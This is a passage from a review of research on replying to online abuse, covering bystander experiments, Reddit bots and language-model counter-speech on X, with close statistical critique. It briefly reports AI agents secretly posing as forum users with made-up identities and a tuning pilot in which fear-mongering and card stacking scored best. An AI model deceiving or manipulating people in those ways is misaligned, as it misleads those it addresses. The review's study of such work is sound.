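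This pattern is worth testing, but it isn't an established finding. Jia and Schumann didn't compare education with no reply on this measure. A simple calculation from their averages gives a p-value of about 0.02, but a table of 40 averages will contain a few such differences by chance. Their comparison of all five groups on the intention to ignore (p = 0.008) narrowly missed the strict threshold they had set to account for testing eight outcomes.

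Jia and Schumann had expected that people who saw the insulting reply would be more willing to insult the harasser, share the racist tweet or side with its author. All three averages were slightly lower than in the control group, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that one rude reply draws bystanders into the hostility. It may have been a weak test, because participants were less sure that this reply was meant as abuse than they were about the purpose of the other three replies.

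About half the participants were Chinese or part-Chinese, so the racist tweet attacked their own group. They may have had stronger reasons to respond than ordinary bystanders, or more practice at ignoring such comments.

### A chatbot that objects

In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how bystanders react to Civilbot, a chatbot that replies to hate speech. They built a copy of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and recruited people who followed sensitive topics and opposed hate speech but usually kept quiet. The analysis covers 52 of them, aged 18 to 27. Each participant chose eight discussions. In each discussion, they read a hateful post and answered questions, then saw a reply from Civilbot, labelled as the platform's own bot. They could like the reply or write their own comment before answering the questions again.

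OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the replies in eight styles, each either a question or a statement, friendly or harsh in tone, and appealing to reason or to emotion. Everyone saw each style once, in random order.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of each choice with Cohen's f. For two groups of equal size, doubling f gives the difference between their means in standard deviations.

| Choice of style | Effect on how good the reply seemed | Effect on whether people accepted it | Effect on readiness to respond |
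|---|---|---|---|
| Reason or emotion | 0.212 | 0.243 | 0.037 |
| Question or statement | 0.148 | 0.112 | 0.005 |
| Friendly or harsh tone | 0.080 | 0.027 | 0.063 |

Whether a reply appealed to reason or emotion made the largest difference to what people thought of it. People accepted reasoned replies more than emotional ones, by about half a standard deviation. Reasoned replies had the greatest advantage in perceived quality when the tone was friendly, and the advantage wasn't statistically significant when the tone was harsh. But no choice of style clearly changed how confident people felt about answering hate speech or how willing they were to take part. The largest of those effects, for tone, was about an eighth of a standard deviation.

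Confidence and willingness rose slightly across all eight styles after people saw Civilbot's reply. No group saw the hateful post without a reply, so some of the rise may come from answering the same questions twice.

The interviews help to explain why the average moved so little. Participants described four reactions, which partly cancel each other out.

- **Guidance:** a good reply gave people arguments or a starting point. One participant saw Civilbot warn against generalising about Koreans and then thought of examples to use in a comment.
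- **Substitution:** a good reply let people who disliked conflict leave the job to the bot. Many were happy to like its comment and go no further. One said, "I don't want to be the pioneer or opinion leader."
- **Discouragement:** a poor reply made some people doubt that they could do better. One reasoned that the AI knew more about the subject and had still failed.
- **Provocation:** a poor reply annoyed others into writing their own. One participant thought that Civilbot had missed the point and "couldn't resist correcting it".

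Wang and colleagues think confidence decides how people react to a poor reply. People who know the topic correct the bot, while those who don't take its failure as a sign that the task is hard. If so, Dana's colleagues from the bus depot might correct the facts in a clumsy reply, while everyone else in the forum becomes quieter. This explanation rests on what people said about themselves in interviews afterwards, which can't show how common each reaction would be in a real thread.

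Bystanders who like a reply instead of writing their own still contribute, because likes are part of how #iamhere pushes abuse down the page. This substitution is a problem mainly when the target needs to hear from people. Dana may get more comfort from messages from three neighbours than from thirty likes on a bot's comment.

Participants generally wanted Civilbot to stay polite, but their own comments were more often harsh. One explained that being harsh "helps me vent".

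### Defending somebody aggressively

Cyberbullying researchers distinguish between constructive and aggressive defending. Constructive defenders comfort the target or ask the bully to stop, while aggressive defenders try to help by threatening or insulting the bully. Macquarie University's *The dark side of cyber defending* summarises a survey of 540 students aged 11 to 15 by Kay Bussey and colleagues. Students who defended others constructively tended to be confident that they could help and to stick to their moral standards online. Those who defended aggressively were less confident and readier to set those standards aside, as bullies often are.

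According to the university's summary, aggressive defending is likely to escalate bullying. That is plausible, but a questionnaire about students' habits can't show what happened after they stepped in. It also can't show whether low confidence leads to aggression, because students who have seen polite objections fail might become both less confident and more aggressive.

Teenagers sometimes accept aggressive help. In *When Is It Helpful to Get Involved*, Leduc, Nagar and colleagues (2024) showed 99 adolescents nine short videos in which somebody defended the target of bullying on Instagram. The researchers randomly assigned about half to see constructive help and the rest to see aggressive help, and asked how helpful or hurtful each act was. The teenagers rated support from the target's friends as helpful whether it was polite or aggressive, and generally accepted aggression from public figures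 too. They were less forgiving of acquaintances, whose help they rated as hurtful when it involved insulting the bully back, but helpful when it involved exposing or blaming the bully.

People may see a friend's anger as loyalty and an acquaintance's as enjoyment of a fight. Ruth barely knows Dana, so a polite request would probably work better for her than an insult. But the participants were rating what would help the target, and the videos ended before the bully could respond.

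Even constructive defending may not stop the bullying. *The role of defenders' and victims' popularity in the effectiveness of defending*, which followed school students over time, found no evidence that having more defenders helped popular or unpopular students any more than others. Its researchers think that defending may do little to reduce later bullying in general, or that it may help some students and harm others, for instance if bullies retaliate or the defence marks the target as vulnerable. The study covered bullying at school, not online, but the same people met day after day, as they do in sustained harassment. Most of the research on tweets involves strangers.

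### When many people object at once

Helping and punishing seem to respond differently to the size of a crowd. The review *Morality in the anthropocene* reports that when more people could punish a wrongdoer, each punishes only slightly less, so the total rises steeply. Suppose ten people each give Colin one unit of punishment. If a thousand people see the post and each gives him 0.7, he receives 700 units instead of ten, even though nobody has done anything extreme and several may think they were restrained.

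The psychologists Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin studied how onlookers see online condemnation. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Moral Outrage Goes Viral, It Can Come Across as Bullying* describes their six experiments, published in 2018, with 3,377 participants in all. In one, people saw a photograph of a charity worker making an obscene gesture beside a sign asking for silence and respect at a military cemetery. People who saw a single comment condemning her admired it, but those who saw the same comment among many similar ones thought worse of it. The pattern also held for a rising comedian and for a member of a white supremacist organisation, although people had less sympathy for the white supremacist.

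An objector's reputation depends partly on what strangers do afterwards. Ruth might write one fair sentence on Monday, and by Wednesday readers might see her as part of a mob because others piled on.

Sawaoka and Monin then ran seven more studies with 3,406 people, summarised in *The paradox of viral outrage* (Reynolds, 2019). Participants saw either two or ten outraged replies to an offensive post. Those who saw ten were angrier at the offender and more convinced that condemning the post was normal, but they also felt more sympathy for the offender and were more likely to think the reaction was excessive. These effects seem to have balanced out, because people who saw ten replies were no more inclined to condemn or punish the offender than people who saw two.

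A crowd might not notice that it has gone too far for two reasons. In one of the studies, participants thought other people felt less sympathy for the offender than they themselves did, so many readers may privately think it's time to stop while assuming that nobody agrees. *How viral outrage can backfire*, from the Association for Psychological Science, also reports that the extra sympathy disappeared when people had to write an outraged reply of their own. People who join a pile-on are therefore less likely to see it as one, even though they are best placed to end it.

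The second set of studies repeats the main finding with new participants, but the same two researchers ran it, and no independent team appears to have replicated the finding. Ten replies are also far fewer than a real pile-on brings. Most importantly for groups like #iamhere, the replies were outraged, such as "You are vile", which Sawaoka quotes in SPSP's *Can online viral outrage change hearts and minds*. Ten calm replies might not arouse the same sympathy.

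Blackwell and colleagues found that people can believe harassment is wrong and still excuse it when the target has done something wrong. They showed 160 people a hostile tweet from a woman called Amy to a woman called Sarah, and told some of them that Sarah had stolen money from an elderly couple. Those who knew about the theft thought that Sarah deserved the abuse more and that it was more justified, but not that it was more appropriate. Whether she had stolen $100 or $10,000 made no difference, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Online harassment perceived as justifiable when calling out bad behavior* (2018).

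In a second experiment, with 432 people, Blackwell and colleagues showed some participants five replies supporting Amy, and showed others the same five plus one objecting to her behaviour. The single objection made people less inclined to see the harassment as justified. This seems to conflict with Zapata and colleagues' finding that one bystander makes no difference, but the two experiments tested different things. People may need a majority to change their minds about how harmful hate speech is, but only one dissenter to notice that a crowd has turned on somebody. If so, a volunteer who arrives late to Colin's thread might do more good by asking people to ease off him than by adding an eleventh rebuke.

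### What people say and what they do

Most of these results describe what people say they would do or how they judge somebody else. Jia and Schumann's experiment shows how unreliable such answers can be. After participants had rated their intentions, the researchers reminded them that their answers were confidential and asked again, expecting more candid answers. Instead, the answers became more flattering, with people saying they were more likely to educate the harasser and less likely to agree with him. Participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear.

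Stated intentions also don't reflect the effort and risk of replying publicly. Of the 34 people in the study by Yang and colleagues, 26 said they never spoke up against cyberbullying that involved only strangers, yet many of them did so in a simulation, where nobody could find out who employed them.

Experiments of this size could also miss effects that would matter on a real site. Suppose 1,000 people see Colin's insult and Ruth's reply raises the share who object from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. Dana would get five more supporters, which she would notice. In a group of 50 participants, the same increase would add an average of only a quarter of a person.

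Studies of real conversations have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Jia and Schumann cite an analysis of German political discussions on Twitter in which counter-speech tended to be followed by more counter-speech, but the original post could have prompted all of it. Gennaro and colleagues avoided this problem with random assignment, and found that xenophobic tweets got fewer likes when they received one of the study's perspective messages. The drop in likes is weak evidence that bystanders changed their minds, though, because some may never have seen the tweet.

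Public data also can't show who reported Colin, sent Dana a kind message or quietly left the forum. A platform could measure all three by hiding the replies to a random selection of abusive posts for a day, then comparing reports, private messages and departures between people who saw those posts and people who saw the others.

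## Public replies posted by bots and language models

Between 2019 and 2024, four teams tested automated replies on people who had just posted abuse. The first two tests dealt with personal attacks and insults on Reddit. The last two dealt with hate speech on X, and only these used a language model to write the replies. None of the tests followed a harassment campaign against one person.

All four teams also left part of the work to people, so no language model chose the posts, wrote the replies and published them on its own. On Reddit, software posted the replies unattended but could only use text that people had prepared. On X, a language model wrote its own text, and a person checked every message before it was posted.

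### Replies built from prewritten parts

For *Artificial intelligence against hate* (2021), Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues ran a bot for about six months in two Reddit forums, r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk. Four of the seven researchers worked for Samurai Labs, the Polish company whose software detected the attacks. The company's slides suggest the bot was active from April to September 2019.

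The team tried to make the bot look human. They bought an account with a posting history, gave it a man's name and made it wait three to six minutes before replying. A team member also used the account every day to chat about octopuses and recommend jazz albums. The software built each reply from interchangeable phrases, with more than 100,000 possible versions. Every reply had a friendly opening and one of three messages: disapproval of the attack, a general remark about respect, or a reminder that there are "people of flesh and blood on the other side of the ...".

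| What people got | People | Attacks per 100 comments, 60 days before | Attacks per 100 comments, 60 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 208 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Remark about respect | 141 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Appeal to empathy | 105 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| No reply | 437 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

All three groups that got a reply improved significantly more than the group that didn't, and the three messages worked about equally well. This is the most encouraging result of the four tests, but it has the weakest design. The team didn't assign people at random, and the control group came from other forums and started out less aggressive. In the 60 days afterwards, people who got the empathy message attacked others exactly as often as the control group did, so their larger improvement comes entirely from having started out more aggressive.

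The choice of dates is another problem. The "before" period runs up to the bot's reply, so it presumably includes the attack that the bot was answering. For someone who wrote 150 comments in those 60 days, that one attack adds about 0.7 to the score, as much as the largest fall in the table. People could qualify with as few as 30 comments. For the control group, the team picked a random moment as the dividing line, and those users also needed to have made at least one earlier attack to qualify. Their score should therefore have dropped a little too, but it didn't, which counts in the study's favour.

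Bilewicz and colleagues also seem to have kept only people who commented at least as much after the reply as before it. If so, anybody who left Reddit because the bot annoyed or shamed them is missing from the results.

Across r/MensRights as a whole, personal attacks fell from 0.90 percent of comments in January to March 2019 to 0.73 percent in June to September, according to slides from Samurai Labs. That is about one fewer attack for every 600 comments. The drop could have other causes, since forums change for many reasons over nine months, but Bilewicz and colleagues say that a comparison with similar forums where no bot was active also supports their result.

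### Ready-made replies to insults

Hemphill and colleagues ran their Reddit bot from November 2019 to April 2020. They did assign people at random, and their sample was much larger. Their 35 handwritten messages fell into seven kinds, most of which came from research on conflict in offices and marriages. The first column of numbers below gives the average number of insults people posted in the following week. The last two columns use a statistical model to compare people who got a reply with people who had the same record but got none.

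| Kind of reply | Example | Insults in the next week | Difference for a user with no earlier insults | Difference if 20 percent of earlier comments were insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.14 | | |
| Appreciate | "We appreciate your opinions, but not your aggressive language" | 1.24 | 32% more | 54% fewer |
| Smooth | "Hey man, do you need a hug?" | 1.25 | 33% more | 33% more |
| Confront | "Stop fighting in here" | 1.28 | 10% more | 45% fewer |
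| Avoid | "this conversation has taken an unfortunate turn" | 1.24 | 3% fewer | 8% fewer |
| Apologize | "I'm sorry someone is getting under your skin" | 1.20 | 2% fewer | 2% more |
| Meme | A picture about staying calm | 1.17 | 1% fewer | 47% more |
| Compromise | "can't we agree to disagree?" | 1.18 | 12% fewer | 3% fewer |

All seven groups that got a reply averaged more insults than the control group. Together they averaged 1.22 insults per person, which is one more than the control group for every 12 people who got a reply from the bot. If the replies had no effect, all seven groups would fall on the same side of the control group about once in 64 tries, which hints at slight harm. But the difference is small, and a few prolific people could easily produce it, since one user can post 192 insults in a week. People were almost equally likely to post another insult with or without a reply.

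The paper's hopeful finding depends on how the effect of a reply varies with a person's earlier rate of insults. The model gives a ratio of 1.064 for getting a reply and 0.987 for each percentage point of that earlier rate, so the two cancel out at about 4.7 percent. At an earlier rate of 2 percent, getting a reply is associated with about 4 percent more insults, and at 10 percent, with about 7 percent fewer.

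Hemphill and colleagues don't report how many people were above the threshold, but most were probably below it, since the average went up. The model also covers only 9,229 of the 23,756 users, apparently those who posted at least one more insult in the following week. Selecting people by what they did after the reply removes some of the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

The abstract is much more positive than the tables. It concludes that automated replies "can effectively reduce" the rate of insults and that appreciation worked best, but according to one of the paper's own headings, the bots had no impact on the rate. The results in the table under that heading are slightly worse than no impact. If 20 percent of someone's earlier comments were insults, the model predicts that insults will make up 5.4 percent of their comments in the next week if they get no reply and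 6.0 percent if they get one.

Frequent insulters who got a reply posted fewer insults, but insults made up a larger share of what they posted. The researchers suggest that these people may have become less active but no nicer. That doesn't fit well with their finding that the replies made no difference to how much people commented.

Appreciation was the only one of the seven kinds of reply to reduce insults by both measures. This is weak evidence in its favor, because if each result were a coin toss, one or two of the seven would come up good both times. Appreciation also came with 32 percent more insults from people with a clean record. Hemphill and colleagues advise moderators against offering a compromise, which did badly on the share of insults but was the only kind of reply that came with significantly fewer insults from people with a clean record. All of these results come from groups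 of 250 to 500 people, and the researchers say they didn't set out to test the individual strategies formally.

Other Reddit users gave the most upvotes to replies that used pictures or expressed dismay, and the fewest to apologies. Upvotes were a poor guide to what the harasser did next, since frequent insulters posted more insults after a reply with a picture.

### GPT-4 and the audience for hateful posts

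The first live test with a language model measured the audience rather than the harasser. From 24 August to 19 September 2023, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer Polish posts that attacked Ukrainian refugees. The account was openly a bot and had no followers.

Four times a day the system searched for recent posts, picked out the hateful ones and randomly chose which of them to answer. For each post it chose, it looked up the most relevant of 23 checked articles about refugees, taxes and benefits. GPT-4 then wrote a reply of up to 200 characters for about five cents, and a person had 45 minutes to approve or reject it.

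The reviewers rejected 406 of 1,282 replies, almost a third. Of these, 238 answered harmless posts that the system had misclassified as hateful. The other 168 were bad replies to hateful posts. Most of the 168 were off topic or read like spam, and 16 contained false or unverified claims. The model was good for its time and drew on a library of checked facts about one narrow topic.

The bot replied to 753 posts, and Podolak and colleagues compared them with 729 posts it did not reply to. For each post, they divided the new likes by the new views.

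| Posts compared | Likes per 1,000 views, no reply | Likes per 1,000 views, bot replied | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts with at least 10 new views | 34.6 | 26.6 | −23% | 0.027 |
| Original posts with at least 100 new views | 36.5 | 33.7 | −8% | 0.279 |
| Replies to others, at least 10 new views | 33.1 | 36.2 | +8% | 0.775 |
| Replies to others, at least 100 new views | 37.9 | 31.9 | −16% | 0.148 |

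The abstract leads with the first row, where engagement fell by over 20 percent. The fall shrinks to 8 percent among posts with at least 100 new views, so the larger figure depends on posts that hardly anybody saw. On a post with 20 views, a single like counts as 50 likes per 1,000 views. The p-values also appear to come from a one-sided test, which checks only for a fall. The third row shows a rise with a p-value of 0.775, whereas a two-sided test, which checks for change in either direction, would give about 0.45. A two-sided test would also roughly double the 0.027, putting it just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Podolak and colleagues report a lower p-value, 0.003, from a second method, but that method treats the average for the answered posts as exact.

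The answered group and the control group weren't quite comparable either. A post left the answered group if GPT-4 wrote a bad reply to it, but no replies were written for the control posts, so none could drop out for that reason. GPT-4 often went off the subject when a post contained a video, a picture or a link, so the answered group probably lost more of those posts. The view counts suggest a real imbalance. Among original posts, the busiest quarter of the control group gained at least 1,701 views each, against 606 in the answered group. One reply from an account without followers is unlikely to have caused a gap that large.

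The clearest effect was on how much other users replied. They wrote 3.2 replies per 1,000 views under original posts that the bot had not answered and 8.1 under those it had. Under posts that were themselves replies, the rates were 2.8 and 13.4. These figures exclude the bot's own replies. Again, the difference was much smaller, and not significant by the ordinary test, among posts with at least 100 new views.

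Podolak and colleagues suspect that many of the extra replies came from the harasser or from people already following the thread. They didn't analyse the tone, so the extra replies could be from people defending refugees or from a harasser swearing at the bot. The difference matters a lot to a target who gets a notification for each reply. Bot replies that linked to an article drew even more answers but didn't reduce likes any further. The bot used links only where it had a relevant article, so the topic may explain why those replies drew more answers.

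### Tailored replies against ready-made ones

*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, by Dominik Bär and two colleagues at LMU Munich, describes the only one of the four tests that compared a language model's replies with human-written ones. Between 7 June and 26 July 2024, the researchers found people on X who had posted hate speech, checked the posts by hand, and randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. The analysis covers 2,664 people, or about 530 per group.

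Two groups got a generic reply, modelled on those of Hangartner and colleagues, that either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences. Two more got a reply with the same purpose that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote for their specific post. The fifth group got no reply. The replies came from ordinary-looking accounts with unisex names that also posted about sunsets and shared NASA news. The researchers then tracked each person for two weeks.

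| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in average toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Generic empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Generic warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| AI empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| AI warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

After adjusting for factors such as earlier behaviour and number of followers, the team found that people who got the generic warning wrote 1.03 fewer hateful posts than the control group. People who got the AI's appeal to empathy were 2.89 percentage points less likely than the control group to delete their post. Before adjustment, about 20 people in the empathy group deleted their post, compared with about 38 in the control group.

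The AI's replies also did worse than the generic ones on two measures. The AI warning was followed by 0.84 more hateful posts than the generic warning, and toxicity rose 2.80 points more after the AI's appeal to empathy than after the generic one. But no group's toxicity differed significantly from the control group's. The toxicity measure is also volatile because it records each person's relative change, so a rise in someone's average score from 0.05 to 0.10 counts as 100 percent. The raw gap between the two empathy groups was 6.75 points, and adjustment removed more than half of it.

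People who got the generic appeal to empathy were also less likely to delete their posts, by 2.62 points (p = 0.055), almost the same drop as with the AI-written appeal. If anything backfired, it was a stranger's appeal to empathy, whether or not AI wrote it. The paper's title suggests instead that AI was the problem. The AI warning did about as well as no reply, and looks bad mainly in comparison with the generic warning, which did unusually well.

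The team collected up to 100 of each person's latest posts from the two weeks. For someone who posts 50 times a day, those cover only the last two days, so an angry burst right after the reply wouldn't show up.

### Eighteen comparisons

Bär and colleagues compared four kinds of reply with no reply on three outcomes, for 12 comparisons. They also compared AI replies with generic ones for each of the two strategies on the same outcomes, for another six. Four of the 18 comparisons had p-values below 0.05, when about one would be expected by chance if the replies had no effect.

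The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. That number is debatable, so the table shows a strict version and a very lenient one that counts only the three outcomes for one pair of groups.

| Result | Original p-value | Corrected for 3 comparisons | Corrected for 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic warning: fewer hateful posts than no reply | 0.022 | 0.066 | 0.40 |
| AI warning: more hateful posts than generic warning | 0.032 | 0.096 | 0.58 |
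| AI empathy: fewer deletions than no reply | 0.0345 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| AI empathy: toxicity rose more than after generic empathy | 0.048 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

None of the results remains statistically significant after the lenient correction, or even after a gentler one that allows a certain share of false positives among the findings.

Luck may still not explain everything, since four significant results in 18 independent comparisons would happen by chance only about 1 percent of the time. But these comparisons aren't independent, because the first two rows both depend on the people who got the generic warning. If that group happened to contain calmer people than usual, that alone would produce both results. One of the four results, the difference between the two warnings, was also no longer significant (p = 0.107) when the team allowed the effects to differ for people who pay for X Premium.

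The extra analysis also found that premium subscribers who got the AI's appeal to empathy went on to post more hate than other recipients (p = 0.012), and that both appeals to empathy made subscribers' posts more toxic. X promotes subscribers' posts and, according to research that Bär and colleagues cite, is less likely to remove them, so subscribers may feel they have little to fear from a stranger's rebuke. But these results also need correcting for multiple comparisons.

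Bär and colleagues doubt that their sample was too small to detect modest benefits, because it was much larger than those of earlier experiments. But they split it into five groups, which left only a little more than a 50% chance of a statistically significant result if deletions rose by 3.6 percentage points, as Gennaro and colleagues found. The experiment would almost certainly have detected the 8.4-point rise that Hangartner and colleagues found. It is therefore fairly good evidence against a large benefit but poor evidence against a small one.

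### Why the tests disagree

One team reports that all its messages worked, and another that its messages worked for some people. A third reports that the audience liked hateful posts less, and a fourth that AI may make things worse. Differences in what the teams did explain some of the disagreement.

| Test | Who wrote the words | Who the sender seemed to be | What the team measured | For how long |
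|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilewicz and colleagues | People, with software combining the parts | A man who used Reddit | The harasser's share of attacks | 60 days |
| Hemphill and colleagues | People | Ordinary Reddit users | The harasser's insults | One week |
| Podolak and colleagues | GPT-4 | A declared bot | Likes and replies from other users | At least six days |
| Bär and colleagues | People or Llama 3 70B | Ordinary X users | The harasser's deletions and later posts | Two weeks |

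The two tests on X don't contradict each other. A reply under Colin's post might make a few readers less inclined to like it without changing Colin's behavior. Neither test could have detected both effects, because Podolak and colleagues didn't follow the harassers and Bär and colleagues didn't count likes.

The results of the two Reddit tests are harder to reconcile, since both teams counted later attacks by the original attackers. They may differ only because the earlier test did not use random assignment. It was the only study that didn't, and it found the most consistent benefits, as studies without random assignment often do.

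Another possibility is that Bilewicz and colleagues' bot made objecting to abuse look like a local norm. Hemphill and colleagues' bot posted 2,708 replies across a huge site over half a year, never replying to the same person twice. Bilewicz and colleagues kept their bot in two forums, where it answered attacks as they came, apparently including repeated attacks by the same person. A regular in r/MensRights could have seen what looked like the same man object to abuse week after week. That looks much more like a norm than a single comment does, and it fits with the small drop in attacks across the whole forum. Hemphill and colleagues had avoided men's rights forums because they considered them unwelcoming to bots, but Bilewicz and colleagues' bot passed as a member. This may have helped, since in Munger's experiment a rebuke had its clearest effect when it came from a popular member of the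 harasser's own group.

The wording also varied widely. Bilewicz's disapproving messages opened with sympathy, such as "i hear you, bro", before asking for kinder words. Llama 3 had instructions to avoid confrontation but still tended to open with a judgment of the post. It answered "JOE BIDEN IS A NAZI" by writing that calling people Nazis without evidence is disrespectful to the victims of actual Nazis. Its warnings often called the post harmful or hateful before mentioning the person's reputation. The generic warnings made no accusations and contained only a reminder that employers and relatives can read old posts.

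The comparison between AI and generic warnings was therefore partly a comparison between an accusation and a piece of advice. Reactance theory would predict that the accusation does worse, whoever writes it. Bär and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that people may have noticed a machine was talking to them and resented it. They didn't ask anyone about this, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

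Counter-speech may also have been less likely to work on X in 2024 than on Twitter in 2020. Bär and colleagues suggest that people had come to expect fewer repercussions on X. But this can't explain why ready-made messages on Reddit already had so little effect in 2019 and 2020.

Chance alone would probably make these four tests disagree somewhat, even if every reply had the same slight effect. All the effects are small, and each study had barely enough people to detect them, if that.

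### Replies from newer models

Llama 3 70B seems to be the newest model in any published field test of how harassers behave after it replies to them. It came out in April 2024, so it is very old by the standards of late 2026, and GPT-4 is a year older. Many of GPT-4's failures in Poland, such as drifting off the subject when a post contained a picture, are problems that newer models handle far better.

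It's less obvious that a model that writes better would change what harassers do. Bär and colleagues also tried GPT-4 before their experiment and saw no difference in quality between its replies and Llama 3's. If Colin resents being corrected by a stranger, he may resent it just as much in better prose. But much of what Llama 3 wrote sounded like a notice from a human resources department, and a model that can be brief, funny or local might avoid some of that resentment. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) offers some support for tailoring replies, but it measured how people judged the replies, not what harassers did.

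Kobayashi, Ben Gal and colleagues, in *Suppressing the Spread of Pro-Russian Narratives on the War in Ukraine*, describe a newer randomized field experiment on X in which language models answer pro-Russian posts almost as soon as they appear. They planned to finish on 15 January and to count likes, reposts and views, but their summary gives no results. The experiment is about propaganda more than abuse, and as in Poland, it measures the audience's response rather than the author's.

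In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues, 2026), several members of the same team explain how they developed the replies. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, write replies and then revise them in response to criticism from 18 simulated users, each a language model imitating a real pro-Russian account. In a final trial with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, the simulated users rated how persuasive they found pro-Russian claims. The average rating was 91 out of 100 for the claims alone, 57 with a plain AI reply, and 50 with a refined one.

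Those effects are far larger than any seen in real people. It's hard to believe that one message would move a committed supporter of Russia by 40 points out of 100. The simulated users were also told to take the reply into account, while a real person can scroll past it. Two human judges preferred the refined replies to the unrefined ones about four times out of five, so the process probably improved the writing. Kronfeld and colleagues posted nothing on X for this work and say that simulated users can't fully stand in for real ones.

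They also illustrate a risk in tuning replies for effect. In their pilot, fear-mongering in an empathic style worked best for stirring emotions, and "card stacking" (showing only the facts that suit one side) in metaphorical language worked best for getting people to share a reply. The team rewarded replies for persuasion, emotion and shareability, and didn't check the facts in individual replies. It says its framework excludes deception, and it has kept the refined prompts private because the same method could improve propaganda.

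Ethical concerns are probably one reason live tests are so rare. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses a discontinued experiment in which researchers secretly released AI agents into an online debating forum. After it ended, moderators and users objected to the covert automation, the made-up identities and the profiling of people who hadn't agreed to take part. Testing whether AI replies work on harassers raises a similar problem, because telling people about the experiment may change how they react. Podolak and colleagues disclosed that they were using a bot. Bär and colleagues used accounts that looked human, told everybody afterwards and let people withdraw, which 15 did.

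Outside controlled experiments, X users can get a public reply from Grok, the platform's built-in AI model, by tagging it under a post, often with the words "is this true?" Renault and colleagues counted 1,555,275 English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and a similar bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025, or more than 6,000 a day (*Fact-check?*, 2026). *Asking Grok* (2026), an analysis of 169,137 exchanges, describes the bot as reactive because it waits for people to call it. Many of its answers reach only small audiences.

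*Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that involved Grok, on subjects such as vaccines and election fraud. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 people who wrote their own correction had received a personal attack, compared with none of the 50 who involved Grok. These exchanges were about false claims, not harassment, but they are relevant to whether AI replies provoke people.

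A difference of 72 percentage points is very large, and the selection rules may explain much of it. Caramancion included only corrections that had received at least one reply. When somebody tags Grok, Grok replies, and that may have been enough to qualify. A correction in a person's own words needed a reply from somebody else, and people who reply on these subjects are often angry. The Grok group may therefore include many exchanges that no other person joined. Caramancion also counted asking Grok whether a claim was true as a correction, and a question gives the other person less to be angry about than a flat contradiction. Correcting someone through Grok may well be safer, but the real difference is probably smaller than 72 points.

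AI can also change the tone of a discussion when people use it to write their own replies. According to *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026), ChatGPT made political discussions less hostile and less toxic. The decline held up in a check on whether polite machine-written text was just diluting the rude comments. But the replies tended to agree more with the politics of whatever they answered, so opinions moved further apart. Some of the civility may just reflect this agreement, which counter-speech by definition lacks.

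## Whether it matters that a machine wrote the reply

Bär and colleagues suspect that people on X noticed that a machine was replying to them and resented it. This is one of three reasons an AI reply might have no effect or do harm, and each would need a different remedy.

The wording may explain the poor results. A person who opened by judging the post, as Llama 3 often did, might have done just as badly. A better prompt or a newer model could fix the wording.

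Colin may also take a good reply badly if he suspects software wrote it, because he may feel patronised or tricked.

Or the reply may fail because a bot's disapproval doesn't matter to Colin. He may have nothing against bots and may even think this one has a point. But a bot doesn't drink in his pub or shop at his business, so he loses nothing by ignoring it, however well the reply is written.

### An experiment to tell them apart

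An experiment could send harassers the same reply and tell them that a person wrote it, that an AI wrote it, or nothing about the author. If the AI label made the reply less effective, the cause could be distrust of machine-written text or the lack of a person whose opinion matters to the harasser. Separating these explanations would require another label, for a reply that an AI drafted and a named person chose to post. Harassers who distrust machine-written text should still distrust this reply, but those who care what other people think should take it almost as seriously as one the person wrote alone.

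| Comparison | If the wording is to blame | If suspicion is to blame | If the missing person is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same AI text, labelled human or AI | No difference | AI label does worse | AI label does worse |
| Same AI text, labelled AI alone or AI draft posted by a named person | No difference | Little difference | Named person does better |
| A person's text and an AI's text, both labelled human | Person's text does better | No difference | No difference |

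Nobody seems to have tested on harassers whether labelling a reply as AI-written changes its effect, and doing so would take a large sample. In Gennaro and colleagues' experiment, replies raised the share of people who deleted their posts from 5.1 to 8.7 percent. If an AI label halved that gain, so that only 6.9 percent deleted their posts, researchers would need about 3,500 people per label for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Testing four labels would take 14,000 harassers, more than five times as many as Bär and colleagues analysed.

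Some of the problems that seem to come from machine authorship probably come from strangers telling people off, since the human-written messages that Hemphill and colleagues' bot sent did no good on average either.

### How machine replies read

Still, older models did write differently from people. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues, 2024) compared 29,181 human replies to hateful posts with 54,136 replies by Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. Reddit users had written about half of the human replies unprompted, and paid workers had written the rest on request. The team generated the Llama 2 replies in four ways: using a plain prompt, prompting for several drafts and having software pick one, training the model with rewards for replies likely to have a good outcome, and fine-tuning it (training it further on real examples).

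The AI replies were slightly more polite on average. Software scored them 2.37 on a scale from 0 to 7, against 2.14 for the human replies. The gap was clearer near the top of the scale, where 20 percent of the AI replies scored a 6, compared with 12 percent of the human ones.

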